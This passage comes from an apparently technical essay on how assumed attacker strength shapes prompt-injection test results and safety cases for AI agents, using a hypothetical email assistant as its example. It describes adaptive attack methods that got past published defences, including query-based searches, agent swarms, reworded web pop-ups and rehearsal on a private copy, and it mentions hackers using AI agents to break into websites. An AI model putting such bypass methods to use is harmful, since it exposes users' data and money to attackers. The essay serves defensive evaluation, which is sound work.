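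This case doesn't show that expertise no longer matters. The researchers got the logs because the attacker was careless, and a more skilled one might have left nothing to find. *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (Axios, 2026), which covers a study of logs that other hackers accidentally exposed, reports that hackers of all skill levels use AI tools. Experts may gain as much from these tools as amateurs do.

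An intrusion can also cost little. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) describes a hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at over 100. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. A researcher who watched the campaign estimated that it used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or about $50 per successful intrusion, counting the failed attempts. The attacker in the OALABS case may have paid even less, since he was using other people's installations.

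Both campaigns targeted ordinary websites and exposed services, not AI agents. An attacker's agent can probe such targets for hours and learn from each response. But someone who emails a stranger's AI assistant may get no response, even with AI help.

Hofer and colleagues' tree search provides better evidence that AI helps with prompt injection. Its texts for many tasks succeeded far less often when a smaller model wrote them. The attacker in that test could watch the target agent, so the result doesn't apply directly to a stranger sending email. But it suggests that assumptions about attackers' skill can become outdated whenever a better model comes out. Assumptions about access may last longer, because a better model doesn't let the sender of an email edit the system prompt.

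### Can the surrounding system replace a robust model?

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't need a robust model, meaning one that attackers can't reliably manipulate. They are writing about classifiers, where robustness usually requires much more compute for training and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

They compare the costs with a simple formula. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes mistakes on attacks only as often as on other inputs. Ignoring the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

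*p* *c*ₐ (*A* − *z*) = (1 − *p*) *c*ₙ *z*.

The left side is the attack loss that the robust model avoids, and the right side is the loss from its extra errors on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to *z* = *pA*. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of inputs, robustness is worthwhile only if accuracy stays above 94.05%.

The answer changes if a successful attack does more damage than an ordinary error, which Raff and colleagues acknowledge is possible. If it does 100 times as much damage, the robust model in the same example is worth having even at about 47% accuracy.

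Attacks on the email assistant may be rare but very harmful, because the attacker chooses what goes wrong. Suppose one email in 100,000 contains an injection, and robustness lowers accuracy from 95% to 94%. The robust model is then justified only if a successful attack does at least about 1,060 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. If the ordinary mistake is a clumsy draft, a leaked contract could easily do that much harm. The formula also treats the share of attacks as fixed, but criminals would probably send more injections if they found that injections worked.

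Raff and colleagues recommend changing the system around the model instead. They suggest, for example, requiring users to sign up with a credit card, adding hand-written rules, and checking a random sample of the model's decisions. The email company could require the user's approval before the assistant writes to a new address. This would satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, because an attacker who knows the rule still needs the user's approval.

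But the rule might not have stopped the fake invoices that Sublime Security intercepted, because the user may well have written to the accounts department before. Requiring approval for every message would cover this case but make the assistant much less useful, and users might start approving messages without reading them. Although rules like these can limit the damage, the model still has to judge some of what it reads.

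Raff and colleagues make exceptions for banks, governments and commercially successful companies whose models go into other people's products. They also expect attacks on the model to eventually become the easiest option as companies fix their ordinary security problems. A developer that sells an email assistant to thousands of businesses should probably start working on robustness sooner than a company that built one for its own staff.

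### Three questions about the email assistant

The right attacker to assume depends on what the company wants to find out.

A developer who wants to know whether anyone can break an email assistant's new injection filter should test it against the strongest attacker who can send email. The testers should know the filter's design and the system prompt, have their own copy of the assistant, and use as much computation as they can. They shouldn't be able to edit the system prompt, because the filter isn't meant to stop an attacker who can. If they find an attack that works reliably, the filter can be broken, but if they don't, the question remains open, since Nasr and colleagues point out that tests can't prove a defence is robust.

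Giving the attacker more access doesn't guarantee a stronger test. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* gives its attacker full access to a network intrusion detector and calls this "intentionally generous". It argues that a defence that works under harsh assumptions should do even better in practice. That follows only if the attacker in the test can do everything a realistic one can. The paper tested three gradient methods that alter the detector's input features, but a real intruder might disguise the traffic in a way that none of these methods would produce. The email company's testers should therefore try simple messages written by a person as well as automated searches.

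If the company wants to know how much it will lose this year, it has to estimate how often each kind of attacker will try. The numbers in this table are invented for a single business that uses the assistant:

| Attacker | Emails per year | Share the assistant reads | Success rate when read | Loss per success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk sender using bought text | 20,000 | 50% | 0.1% | $500 | $5,000 |
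| Fraudster who has practised on their own copy | 50 | 80% | 5% | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Well-funded team | 0.02 (one every 50 years) | 100% | 90% | $2 million | $36,000 |

The total expected loss is $81,000. If the company assumed that bulk senders also succeeded 90% of the time, its estimate for them alone would rise from $5,000 to $4.5 million. But leaving out the well-funded team because it is unlikely to attack would remove nearly half of that total. A worst-case test can help estimate that team's success rate, but not how often it will attack.

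To decide which defence to buy, the company also has to predict how attackers will respond. Suppose a filter costs $10,000 a year and stops 90% of the successful bulk attacks, half of the fraudsters' and none of the well-funded team's. At first it would prevent $24,500 in losses a year. If the fraudsters then practised against the filter until they could get past it, that would fall to $4,500, less than the filter costs.

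An approval rule might cost $25,000 a year in staff time and prevent 80% of all losses, saving $64,800. It would still save $42,000 if the fraudsters and the well-funded team learned to trick users into approving half of their attacks. On these numbers, the approval rule is the better purchase. A $2,000 filter would also pay for itself if the company bought nothing else, even after the fraudsters learned to beat it.

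## How a wrong attacker model changes a defence's measured strength

A company deciding between an injection filter and an approval rule needs to know what share of attacks each would stop. It usually has to rely on a published test, where the result can vary widely with the attacker the researchers chose. When two teams used AgentDojo to test PIGuard, a small classifier that screens the text an agent reads, their attacks' success rates ranged from 0% to 71%.

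| Agent's model | Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Fixed text | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Six rounds of revision, learning only how many tasks each text hijacked | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The same six rounds | 4.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Up to 800 queries, with PIGuard's confidence score after each | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same 800 queries | 71% |

The first three results come from *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) and the other two from Nasr and colleagues. The models and test cases also differ, so the attackers don't explain the whole spread. But only the attacker changed between the first two rows, and the defence went from a perfect score to failing in more than a quarter of cases.

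### An attacker who is too weak

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, each with the methods they thought most likely to work against it. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted from untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
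| RPO | Adds a prompt tuned to prevent jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a classifier | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the data stops a model from repeating a secret phrase | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
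| MELON | Reruns the agent on a substitute task | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

These attackers had different kinds of access. Only one attack, on RPO, used gradients, and a second attack on RPO did slightly better without them. For that second attack, the researchers trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, a method they also used on Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. The attacker model read the methods section of each defence's paper and made 32 runs of five tries at every test item. Its score depended partly on the probability the defended model gave a chosen output, which many commercial services don't reveal.

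An automated search attacked the eight defences tested on AgentDojo by rewriting the injection based on the agent's replies and tool calls. When the defence was a classifier, the search also received its verdict and confidence score. An outsider could get such scores from Protect AI's detector or PromptGuard, which anyone can download, but Model Armor is proprietary. To see the tool calls, the outsider would need their own copy of the agent and a good guess at the user's request.

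The search was allowed 800 queries, but when it succeeded it usually needed far fewer. Successful attacks on spotlighting with Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 14 queries, and the median was no higher than 110 for any pairing of defence and model. An attacker with their own copy could easily make that many queries, so assuming that the attacker gets feedback is a stronger assumption than the number of tries.

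More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. They didn't know which defences were running, but they saw the user's task and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The contest shared 29 scenarios with the automated search. Together, the contestants broke 100% of them, while the search broke 69%. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The 100% figure therefore applies to a crowd in which only one person has to succeed at each scenario. That is a reasonable model of the attackers a popular product faces, but not of a single criminal.

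The best-known result, a jump in attack success from 1% under static attacks to over 95% under adaptive ones, depends partly on the model tested. The 1% was for spotlighting on a model that MetaSecAlign had already trained to resist injections. Without spotlighting, the same static text succeeded only 5% of the time on that model, so the low figure is mostly due to the model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attacks succeeded 28% of the time against spotlighting and 21% against sandwiching. On GPT-5 Mini, static attacks never succeeded, even with no defence, and the adaptive search succeeded only 47% of the time against spotlighting and 69% against sandwiching.

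A static test on GPT-5 Mini would thus have given any defence a perfect score, even one that did nothing. Ma and colleagues had the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, against which the static attack succeeded 0.3% of the time without a defence.

Their adaptive attacker has much less access than the search Nasr and colleagues used. It doesn't know the user's request or which defence is running, and it learns only how many of several tasks each injected text hijacked. An attacker who redirects payments could count successes by watching the money arrive. They would still need several agents to read each new version of the text, which they could arrange on their own copy of the agent or perhaps on a busy web page. Even this attacker raised the success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which removes suspected injections from what the agent reads.

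Defences that restrict the agent's actions did better than those that screen text. On GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, which limits the tools an agent can use, and 6.4% against DRIFT, which holds the agent to a plan based on the user's request. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most security claims for such defences still rest on static benchmarks and the field has no standard adaptive test for them.

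A comparison of static and adaptive attacks can also exaggerate how much a defence weakens under adaptive attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that static attacks on PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had low success rates, while adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The static rates cover 420 cases. Because testing every adaptive attack on all 420 was impractical, the adaptive rates cover only 40, which were chosen because they were vulnerable. Some of the gap may therefore come from the choice of cases.

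### An attacker with the wrong strengths

A filter for gibberish can do well in a white-box test and still fail against someone with no access to the model. Suppose a company puts one in front of its email assistant. The filter uses a small language model to calculate how surprising a text is, a measure called perplexity. For a text of *m* tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₘ, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/*m*) Σ log P(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁)).

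If the small model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If it gives every token a probability of 1 in 5,000, as it might for a string of unrelated fragments, the perplexity is 5,000. The company sets the filter to reject anything above 500.

Suppose a tester attacks the assistant with GCG, whose strings don't have to make sense. If the filter stops 98 of 100 such strings and the other two succeed, the company can truthfully report a 2% success rate in a white-box test. Then somebody with no access to the model writes an email that looks like a vendor's inquiry. The filter stops it about as often as it stops ordinary mail, perhaps once in 100 times. If the model follows the instructions in 20% of the emails that get through, this attack succeeds about ten times as often as the white-box one.

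These numbers are invented, but they show where the test went wrong. An attacker who holds the weights could also have written a polite email, or could have changed the search to minimise

L(*x*) + *λ* log PPL(*x*),

where L is GCG's usual loss, PPL is the perplexity and *λ* sets how much fluency counts. The test measured one unmodified algorithm, and the company described the result as if it covered everyone with the same access.

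In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in one of the defences they tested, SnapGuard, which filters screenshots by looking for suspicious phrases and measuring visual complexity. They showed web agents imitations of ten real websites, each with a pop-up that looked like an ordinary notice. Clicking the pop-up's button either downloaded a file or led to a page that asked for a password or a permission.

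Attacks that used fixed pop-ups against browser agents succeeded 15.9% of the time against SnapGuard, compared with 89.3% without a defence. But that result depended on a visual feature the attacker didn't need. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from its complexity check, which reacted to the plain borders in the researchers' screenshots. When an attacker could revise the wording and background over up to ten rounds, the success rate rose to 80.6%.

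An attacker with more freedom can also do worse because it uses attempts on less effective techniques. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios when the attacker could use any technique. When the attacker could only fake a turn in the conversation, the model held out in only 36%. They recommend that evaluations report which techniques the attacks covered as well as how often they succeeded, because an untested technique may be the one that works.

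### An attacker without a budget

A simple formula shows how repeated attempts add up. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the figure for 90 attempts, about 60%, to show that allowing more attempts can greatly raise the success rate a test measures. It also warns that this calculation may not describe adaptive attacks or targets of unequal difficulty.

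If some agents are harder to attack than others, making many attempts on one agent can have a very different chance of success from attacking many agents once each. The table compares three groups of agents, each with an average attack success rate of 1%. It gives the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts on one randomly chosen agent, and in single attempts on 300 separately chosen agents.

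| How the 1% average arises | One agent, 300 attempts | 300 agents, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent gives in 1% of the time | 95% | 95% |
| One agent in ten gives in 10% of the time, the rest never | 10% | 95% |
| One agent in 100 always gives in, the rest never | 1% | 95% |

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) draws the same distinction for jailbreaks. If *p*, the chance that one attempt succeeds, varies between targets and E is the average over them, *n* attempts on one target succeed at least once with probability 1 − E[(1 − *p*)ⁿ], while a new target each time gives 1 − (1 − E[*p*])ⁿ. The first is never larger than the second. A test that reports only the average *p* can therefore be roughly right for a bulk sender but greatly overstate the chance of success for someone who keeps attacking the same finance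 director.

The bulk sender's attempts may not be independent either. If 300 customers use the same product with the same settings and receive the same email, it may work on nearly all of them or on none. The expected number of victims is still three, but the actual number can vary more.

Repeating an attack on one agent helps only if something changes between tries. To check this in jailbreak tests, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of tries. A result close to 1 means the tries differed. If an agent always responds identically to the same email, sending it 300 times amounts to one attempt.

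Later attempts can also succeed more often than the formula assumes if the attacker learns from failures, or less often if a defender notices the attack. Two studies from November 2026 show how much real results differ from the formula in each direction.

Damianakis and Psounis attacked Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, in 97 AgentDojo scenarios. The first attempt broke four of them, or 4.1%. Allowing up to 601 attempts per scenario raised the total to only six. The formula predicts that nearly every scenario would fall, so a few scenarios were probably much easier than the rest, as in the Opus 5 coding test. Repeated attempts helped much more against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model. The same method broke 10.4% of its scenarios at the first attempt and 68.2% within 601.

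Google researchers found the opposite with a stronger attacker, whose success rate rose faster than the formula predicts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 AI agents that work on an injection together, sharing notes and a ranking of their best texts. They try to make a model call a harmless tool unrelated to the user's task. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model in the test, they succeeded in 13% of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within 320. If the chance per attempt had been constant, they would have succeeded in about 26% within 320. The most likely explanation is that the agents were learning as they went.

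The attackers could also learn from other scenarios. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, a swarm running on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 66% of the time within 150 attempts when it started with a fixed list of strategies. It succeeded 95% of the time when it started with an empty list but could add whatever had worked in earlier scenarios. A limit of 150 attempts per scenario therefore greatly understates the practice behind the later attacks. It would also understate the practice of a criminal who had already attacked other customers of the same product.

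Attempts can also differ in how much computation they need. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that an attempt by their system takes 0.6 seconds of GPU time, while one by PIMiner, a competing attacker, takes 14.5 seconds with training included. They therefore gave the attackers equal computation rather than equal numbers of attempts. On Qwen3.6-35B, their system succeeded in 68.2% of scenarios with up to 601 attempts, and PIMiner succeeded in 57.3% with 32. CtH, which had learned from attacking other models, succeeded in 84.1% with 41. Limiting each attacker to 32 attempts would have favoured PIMiner and CtH, which had trained beforehand.

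Researchers also use "success rate" for different quantities. In one challenge of the human contest, only 0.4% of submissions got past MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking on, but the challenge counts as broken because at least one worked. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter measure that counts a jailbreak as successful only if it works on every try. Counting success on any try fits an attacker who can keep trying, but the reliability of the finished text matters more to an attacker who rehearses in private and sends a single email.

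### An attacker who is missing

Some newer benchmarks, like AgentDojo, leave out malicious plugins. Ma and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the model, the software that runs its tools or the defence. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) likewise limits its attacker to retrieved documents and tool outputs, and excludes stolen weights, poisoned training data and access to the running system. These limits are sensible for a study of prompt injection, but a company would be wrong to treat a low score as a measure of the whole agent's security.

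Suppose a company's agent encounters 90 malicious emails and ten malicious plugins in a year. The emails succeed 1% of the time and the plugins 50% of the time, so the expected number of successful attacks is 5.9, of which 0.9 come from emails. A filter that halved the emails' success rate would halve the attack success rate on a benchmark that tests only emails, but it would reduce the expected total by less than 8%.

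A benchmark can also cover a channel but omit some of the attackers who use it. An earlier test for web agents used pop-ups that stated the malicious request openly, and several defences cut the attacks' success rate to nearly zero. Zhang and colleagues worded their pop-ups innocently and put the malicious address in the page's code, where it doesn't appear in a screenshot. Most defences had little or no effect against these pop-ups. WARD-2B, a detector trained to recognise injections on web pages, lowered the success rate on browser agents only from 89.3% to 87.0%.

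The researchers also retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages, which brought the attack success rate down to zero. But that rate was measured on fixed pages, so it doesn't show how the retrained detector would do against an attacker who adapted to it. The retrained detector also raised false alarms on 76.7% of harmless pop-ups shown to browser agents, up from 1.1%. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general, which would make it hard to use on the real web.

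### Do defences keep their ranking?

In the web-agent study, the best defence in the weak test was not the best in the strong one, so a buyer could not rely on the weak test even to rank the defences. The table gives the attacker's success rate against browser agents, which read the page's clickable elements as well as a screenshot, and against agents that see only the screenshot.

| Defence | Browser agent, fixed attack | Browser agent, adaptive attack | Screenshot agent, fixed attack | Screenshot agent, adaptive attack |
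|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| ICD, which adds examples of cautious behaviour to the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD-2B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |

SnapGuard was the best defence against fixed attacks on both browser and screenshot agents, by a wide margin on browser agents. Against adaptive attacks, DeAction was best on browser agents and ICD was best on screenshot agents. DeAction interrupted the browser agent in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages, while SnapGuard never did, so a company might reasonably reject DeAction as well as SnapGuard.

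Zhang and colleagues also tried the adapted pages on two other open models without further tuning. On browser agents, the pages succeeded 84.1% of the time on Gemma-4-12B and 94.7% on Muse-Glimmer-30B. Success rates were below 2% in the earlier experiments on GPT-5 and Claude, but the difference may not mean that tuning transferred better here. The fixed pages had already beaten the original agent about 90% of the time with no defence, so this attack needed little tuning. The result shows that an attacker can prepare such pages without querying the target, but not that finely tuned attacks transfer well to stronger models.

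In Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard also fell from first of three defences against the static attack to last against the adaptive one. The static attack succeeded 0% of the time against PIGuard, 2.6% against DRIFT and 7.2% against Protect AI's detector. The adaptive attack's success rates were 28.0%, 6.4% and 15.4%, respectively.

The ranking of defences changed less between static and adaptive attacks when Nasr and colleagues tested them on Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard and MELON tied for best against the static attack, which never succeeded against either, and they were still the two best under adaptive attack, with attack success rates of 71% and 89%. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded against any defence, so they all tied. The adaptive search succeeded most often against Protect AI's detector, at 81%, and least often against spotlighting, at 47%, although spotlighting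 had been almost useless on Gemini. The best defence therefore depends on the model as well as the attacker.

Rankings of models, as opposed to defences added around them, were much more stable in tests by Kurakin and colleagues, who kept the method the same and varied the model that ran the attacking agents. Of the four Gemini attackers, Gemini 3.6 Flash was the least capable and Gemini 4 Argon the most.

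| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 99% | 99% |

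Only models next to each other in the ranking swapped places, and the differences between them were small. A more capable attacker probably affects every model similarly, whereas an attacker who adapts to a particular defence can remove whatever accidental clue that defence relied on. A weak adaptive attacker may therefore be enough for choosing between models, but fixed attacks are a poor basis for choosing between filters.

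Weaker attackers can miss a serious weakness in a model even when they rank models in the same order as a stronger attacker does. The three less capable Gemini attackers never broke Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios. The usual 95% confidence interval for that result has an upper limit of about 4%, but it accounts only for chance in the choice of scenarios, and the strongest attacker succeeded 13% of the time.

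### What an evaluation should state

A reader can apply a success rate to their own agent only if the evaluation answers these questions:

- **What could the attacker write and read, and which attackers did the test leave out?** A label can be wrong as well as vague. Ma and colleagues describe the attacks by Nasr and colleagues as white-box, although only one of them used gradients.
- **What did the attacker know?** The answer should cover the user's request, the system prompt and the defence separately.
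- **What did the attacker learn after each attempt?** A success signal, a classifier's score and the agent's reasoning are worth different amounts. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, letting it see Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning raised its success rate from 0% to 8%.
- **How many attempts did the attacker have?** A curve of success against attempts is more useful than one figure. The evaluation should also count training and practice on other targets, and give the cost of an attempt.
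- **Who or what produced the attacks?** The evaluation should name the attacking model and say whether it adapted to this defence. It should also include some attacks written by people.
- **What counts as success, and in how many cases?** Static and adaptive attacks should face the same cases, and the agent should face them without the defence as well.
- **What does the defence cost?** PIGuard and Protect AI's detector reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by between a quarter and a half in the tests by Ma and colleagues.

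Evaluators should also report how often the agent read the attack. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, placed injections in the results of an agent's first to fifth tool calls, with 20 trials at each position. The success rate fell from 60% at the first call to zero at the fourth and fifth. This drop is weak evidence of growing resistance because the tasks normally took only three calls, and the agent finished before reaching the injection in 16 of the 20 trials at the fourth position and 19 at the fifth. Even if the agent had read every injection, zero successes in 20 trials would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%.

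A usable statement for the Google test would be that 16 cooperating agents running on Gemini 4 Argon could write part of one tool result and got a score after every attempt. They made another copy of the model call an unrelated, harmless tool in 13 of 100 invented scenarios within 150 attempts, and in 34 within 320. The researchers had switched off Google's protections outside the model. A developer who keeps those protections on, or whose likely attackers get one try and no feedback, could then see that the 34% figure doesn't apply to their agent.

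## How attacker assumptions enter the safety case for a deployed agent

A test result covers only one attacker and one configuration. To use such results to support a conclusion about a deployed agent, a company can write a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows the UK Ministry of Defence in defining a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". The main claim might be that attacks on an email assistant will cost a business less than a certain amount each year. Smaller claims, each with its own evidence, support the main claim, and the argument explains why it follows from them.

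*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes safety cases that rely on a model's inability to do harm from those that rely on safeguards. An email assistant needs safeguards because it must be able to send messages, and an attacker can use that ability to leak them. How well a safeguard works depends on the attacker.

### Where the attacker enters the argument

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a user cause large-scale harm. The attacker is a user who jailbreaks the assistant, but the structure of the case also suits prompt injection. Assumptions about the attacker enter the case in three places.

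Attacker assumptions enter the case partly through its scope. It covers only novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The developer needs separate evidence that the assistant doesn't add much risk in any other way, such as by helping experts.

Attacker assumptions also enter through the *test evidence*. The developer hires a red team whose members are on average more competent than the novice attackers and have at least the same resources and information. They earn large sums for getting past the safeguards and own no shares in the company, since shares could give them a reason to fail. They can't commit crimes, so experts estimate how much illegal methods would help a real attacker return after a ban.

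The attacker also enters as a *frequency*. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year, *D* the average damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. The expected damage per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Safeguards reduce *R* by making each attempt take longer. Suppose ten people a year each have a 10% chance of success after 20 days of work. All ten would spend up to 30 days trying, but only five would spend up to 60. Without safeguards, one attempt a year succeeds on average. If getting past the safeguards adds 30 days, for a total of 50, five people give up and the average falls to one success every two years.

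The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* also starts with the attacker. In its five-step plan, which Clymer and colleagues follow, the developer describes the attacker and the harm, describes the safeguards, evaluates them over two steps, and then assembles the results into an argument.

Parts of the example don't carry over to the email assistant. Identity checks and account bans don't stop a stranger who only sends email, and time is a poor measure of attacker effort when one injection can go to thousands of people. A leak takes seconds, while the example assumes harm that takes days or weeks of work with the model. Clymer and colleagues leave faster harms as an open question.

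### What developers publish about injection

A company building an agent often starts with the model developer's own test results. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports several tests with different attackers. The percentages for coding, computer use and browsing are shares of attempts, and the fractions show how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt.

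| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed attacks from public contests | 1 or 15 | 0.1% with one attempt, 1.0% with 15 | Not reported |
| Coding, older attacker | Practised on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models | 200 | 9.26%, 31/40 | 2.05%, 18/40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Trained for longer on more varied attacks | 200 | 56.87%, 38/40 | 12.80%, 36/40 |
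| Computer use | Optimised on the test scenarios | 200 | 0.07%, 2/14 | 0.07%, 2/14 |
| Browsing | Used attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64%, 10/110 | 0%, 0/110 |

The attacker's preparation made a large difference in the two coding tests. With the same scenarios and number of attempts, the better-trained attacker succeeded about six times as often. The safeguard was a set of probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Against the stronger attacker, the probes blocked more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but saved only two of the 38 scenarios. They would therefore help a good deal against someone who sends a single attack but very little against someone with 200 tries.

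Most of the coding results describe an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5.1. A classifier can switch the agent to Opus 4.8 when a request looks like a possible cyberattack. Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses in the test with the older attacker, and every successful attack in both coding tests happened when it was responding. This safeguard against users who want help with hacking may therefore have made the agent easier for outsiders to hijack, although switching models made no noticeable difference on the Gray Swan benchmark.

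The stronger attacker never succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But the classifier had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, so the remaining ones were probably easier to resist than the full set.

Published attack success rates for an unchanged model can also rise from one document to the next. In the coding test with thinking on, Opus 5's own system card reported a rate of 0.56%, with successes in 13 of 40 scenarios. The September card reports 2.68% and 27 of 40 scenarios for the older attacker, and 90.93% and all 40 for the stronger one. For Fable 5, Digital Applied (2026) cites a June figure of 0.41%, compared with 9.70% in September.

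The fallback probably explains part of the rise, but June's figure for Opus 4.8 was only 2.09%. In September, attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered for Fable 5.1, so something else probably changed too, such as the attacker or the mix of requests. On the Gray Swan benchmark, The Decoder had reported 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The September figure is 4.8%, with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks in the benchmark.

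Anthropic doesn't say whether the coding attacker could learn from the model's responses during its 200 attempts, or how much computation the attacker used. It again calls its threat model permissive. That description is reasonable for a company's private agent, but less so for a product that anyone can subscribe to. The card's example is an email sent to a thousand inboxes, which gives the attacker a thousand attempts while each victim sees only one.

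OpenAI's latest figures are harder to apply. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect injection. A 2.87% failure rate could be excellent if the attacker had practised on the model, or poor if the test used a list of old attacks.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google attacks apps such as Gmail and Docs with a defence on and then off. It reports that training Gemini to ignore injected instructions lowered the attacks' success rate, but doesn't give the rate, the number of attempts or the feedback the attacker received. The swarm test on Gemini 4 Argon is more useful for a safety case because Google's researchers stated all three.

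### A short case for the email assistant

Suppose a business will use the email assistant only if it expects to lose less than $25,000 a year to injected emails. The assistant's safety case has four claims, with numbers invented for this example.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption about attackers |
|---|---|---|
| *Access*: outsiders can only send the assistant emails and invitations | Staff review every plugin, and only administrators can change settings | Nobody supplies malicious software or takes over an administrator's account |
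| *Exposure*: the assistant reads at most 100 injected emails a year | Mail filter logs, with an allowance for emails the filter missed | Attackers don't become much more active |
| *Resistance*: at most 1% of these emails succeed | No successes in 300 test scenarios with one attempt each | Real senders are no better prepared than the testers |
| *Damage*: a success costs $20,000 on average | The assistant can't make payments and needs the user's approval to write to a new address | Attackers can't change these rules or trick users into approving bad messages |

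The expected loss is at most 100 × 1% × $20,000 = $20,000, which is below the limit. The 1% is the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval for zero successes in 300 independent scenarios. This bound applies to real emails only if they resemble the test emails.

**The attacker gets their own copy of the product.** The resistance claim fails because the testers had never practised on the product. Suppose five of the 100 emails come from people who have rehearsed on their own subscription, and 30% of those emails succeed. The expected number of successes rises from 1 to 2.45, and the expected loss rises to $49,000. The business would see nothing unusual in its logs, since the number of emails is the same. It would have to repeat the test with people who have their own copy to find out whether the claim holds against attackers who have practised.

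**The attacker gains 300 attempts.** If somebody sends 300 different injections to one employee, the exposure claim fails. At a 1% success rate, three would succeed on average, adding $60,000 to the expected loss if each does separate damage. If every success steals the same messages, only the first does damage. The chance of at least one success would be 95% if the attempts were independent, raising the expected loss by $19,000 to $39,000.

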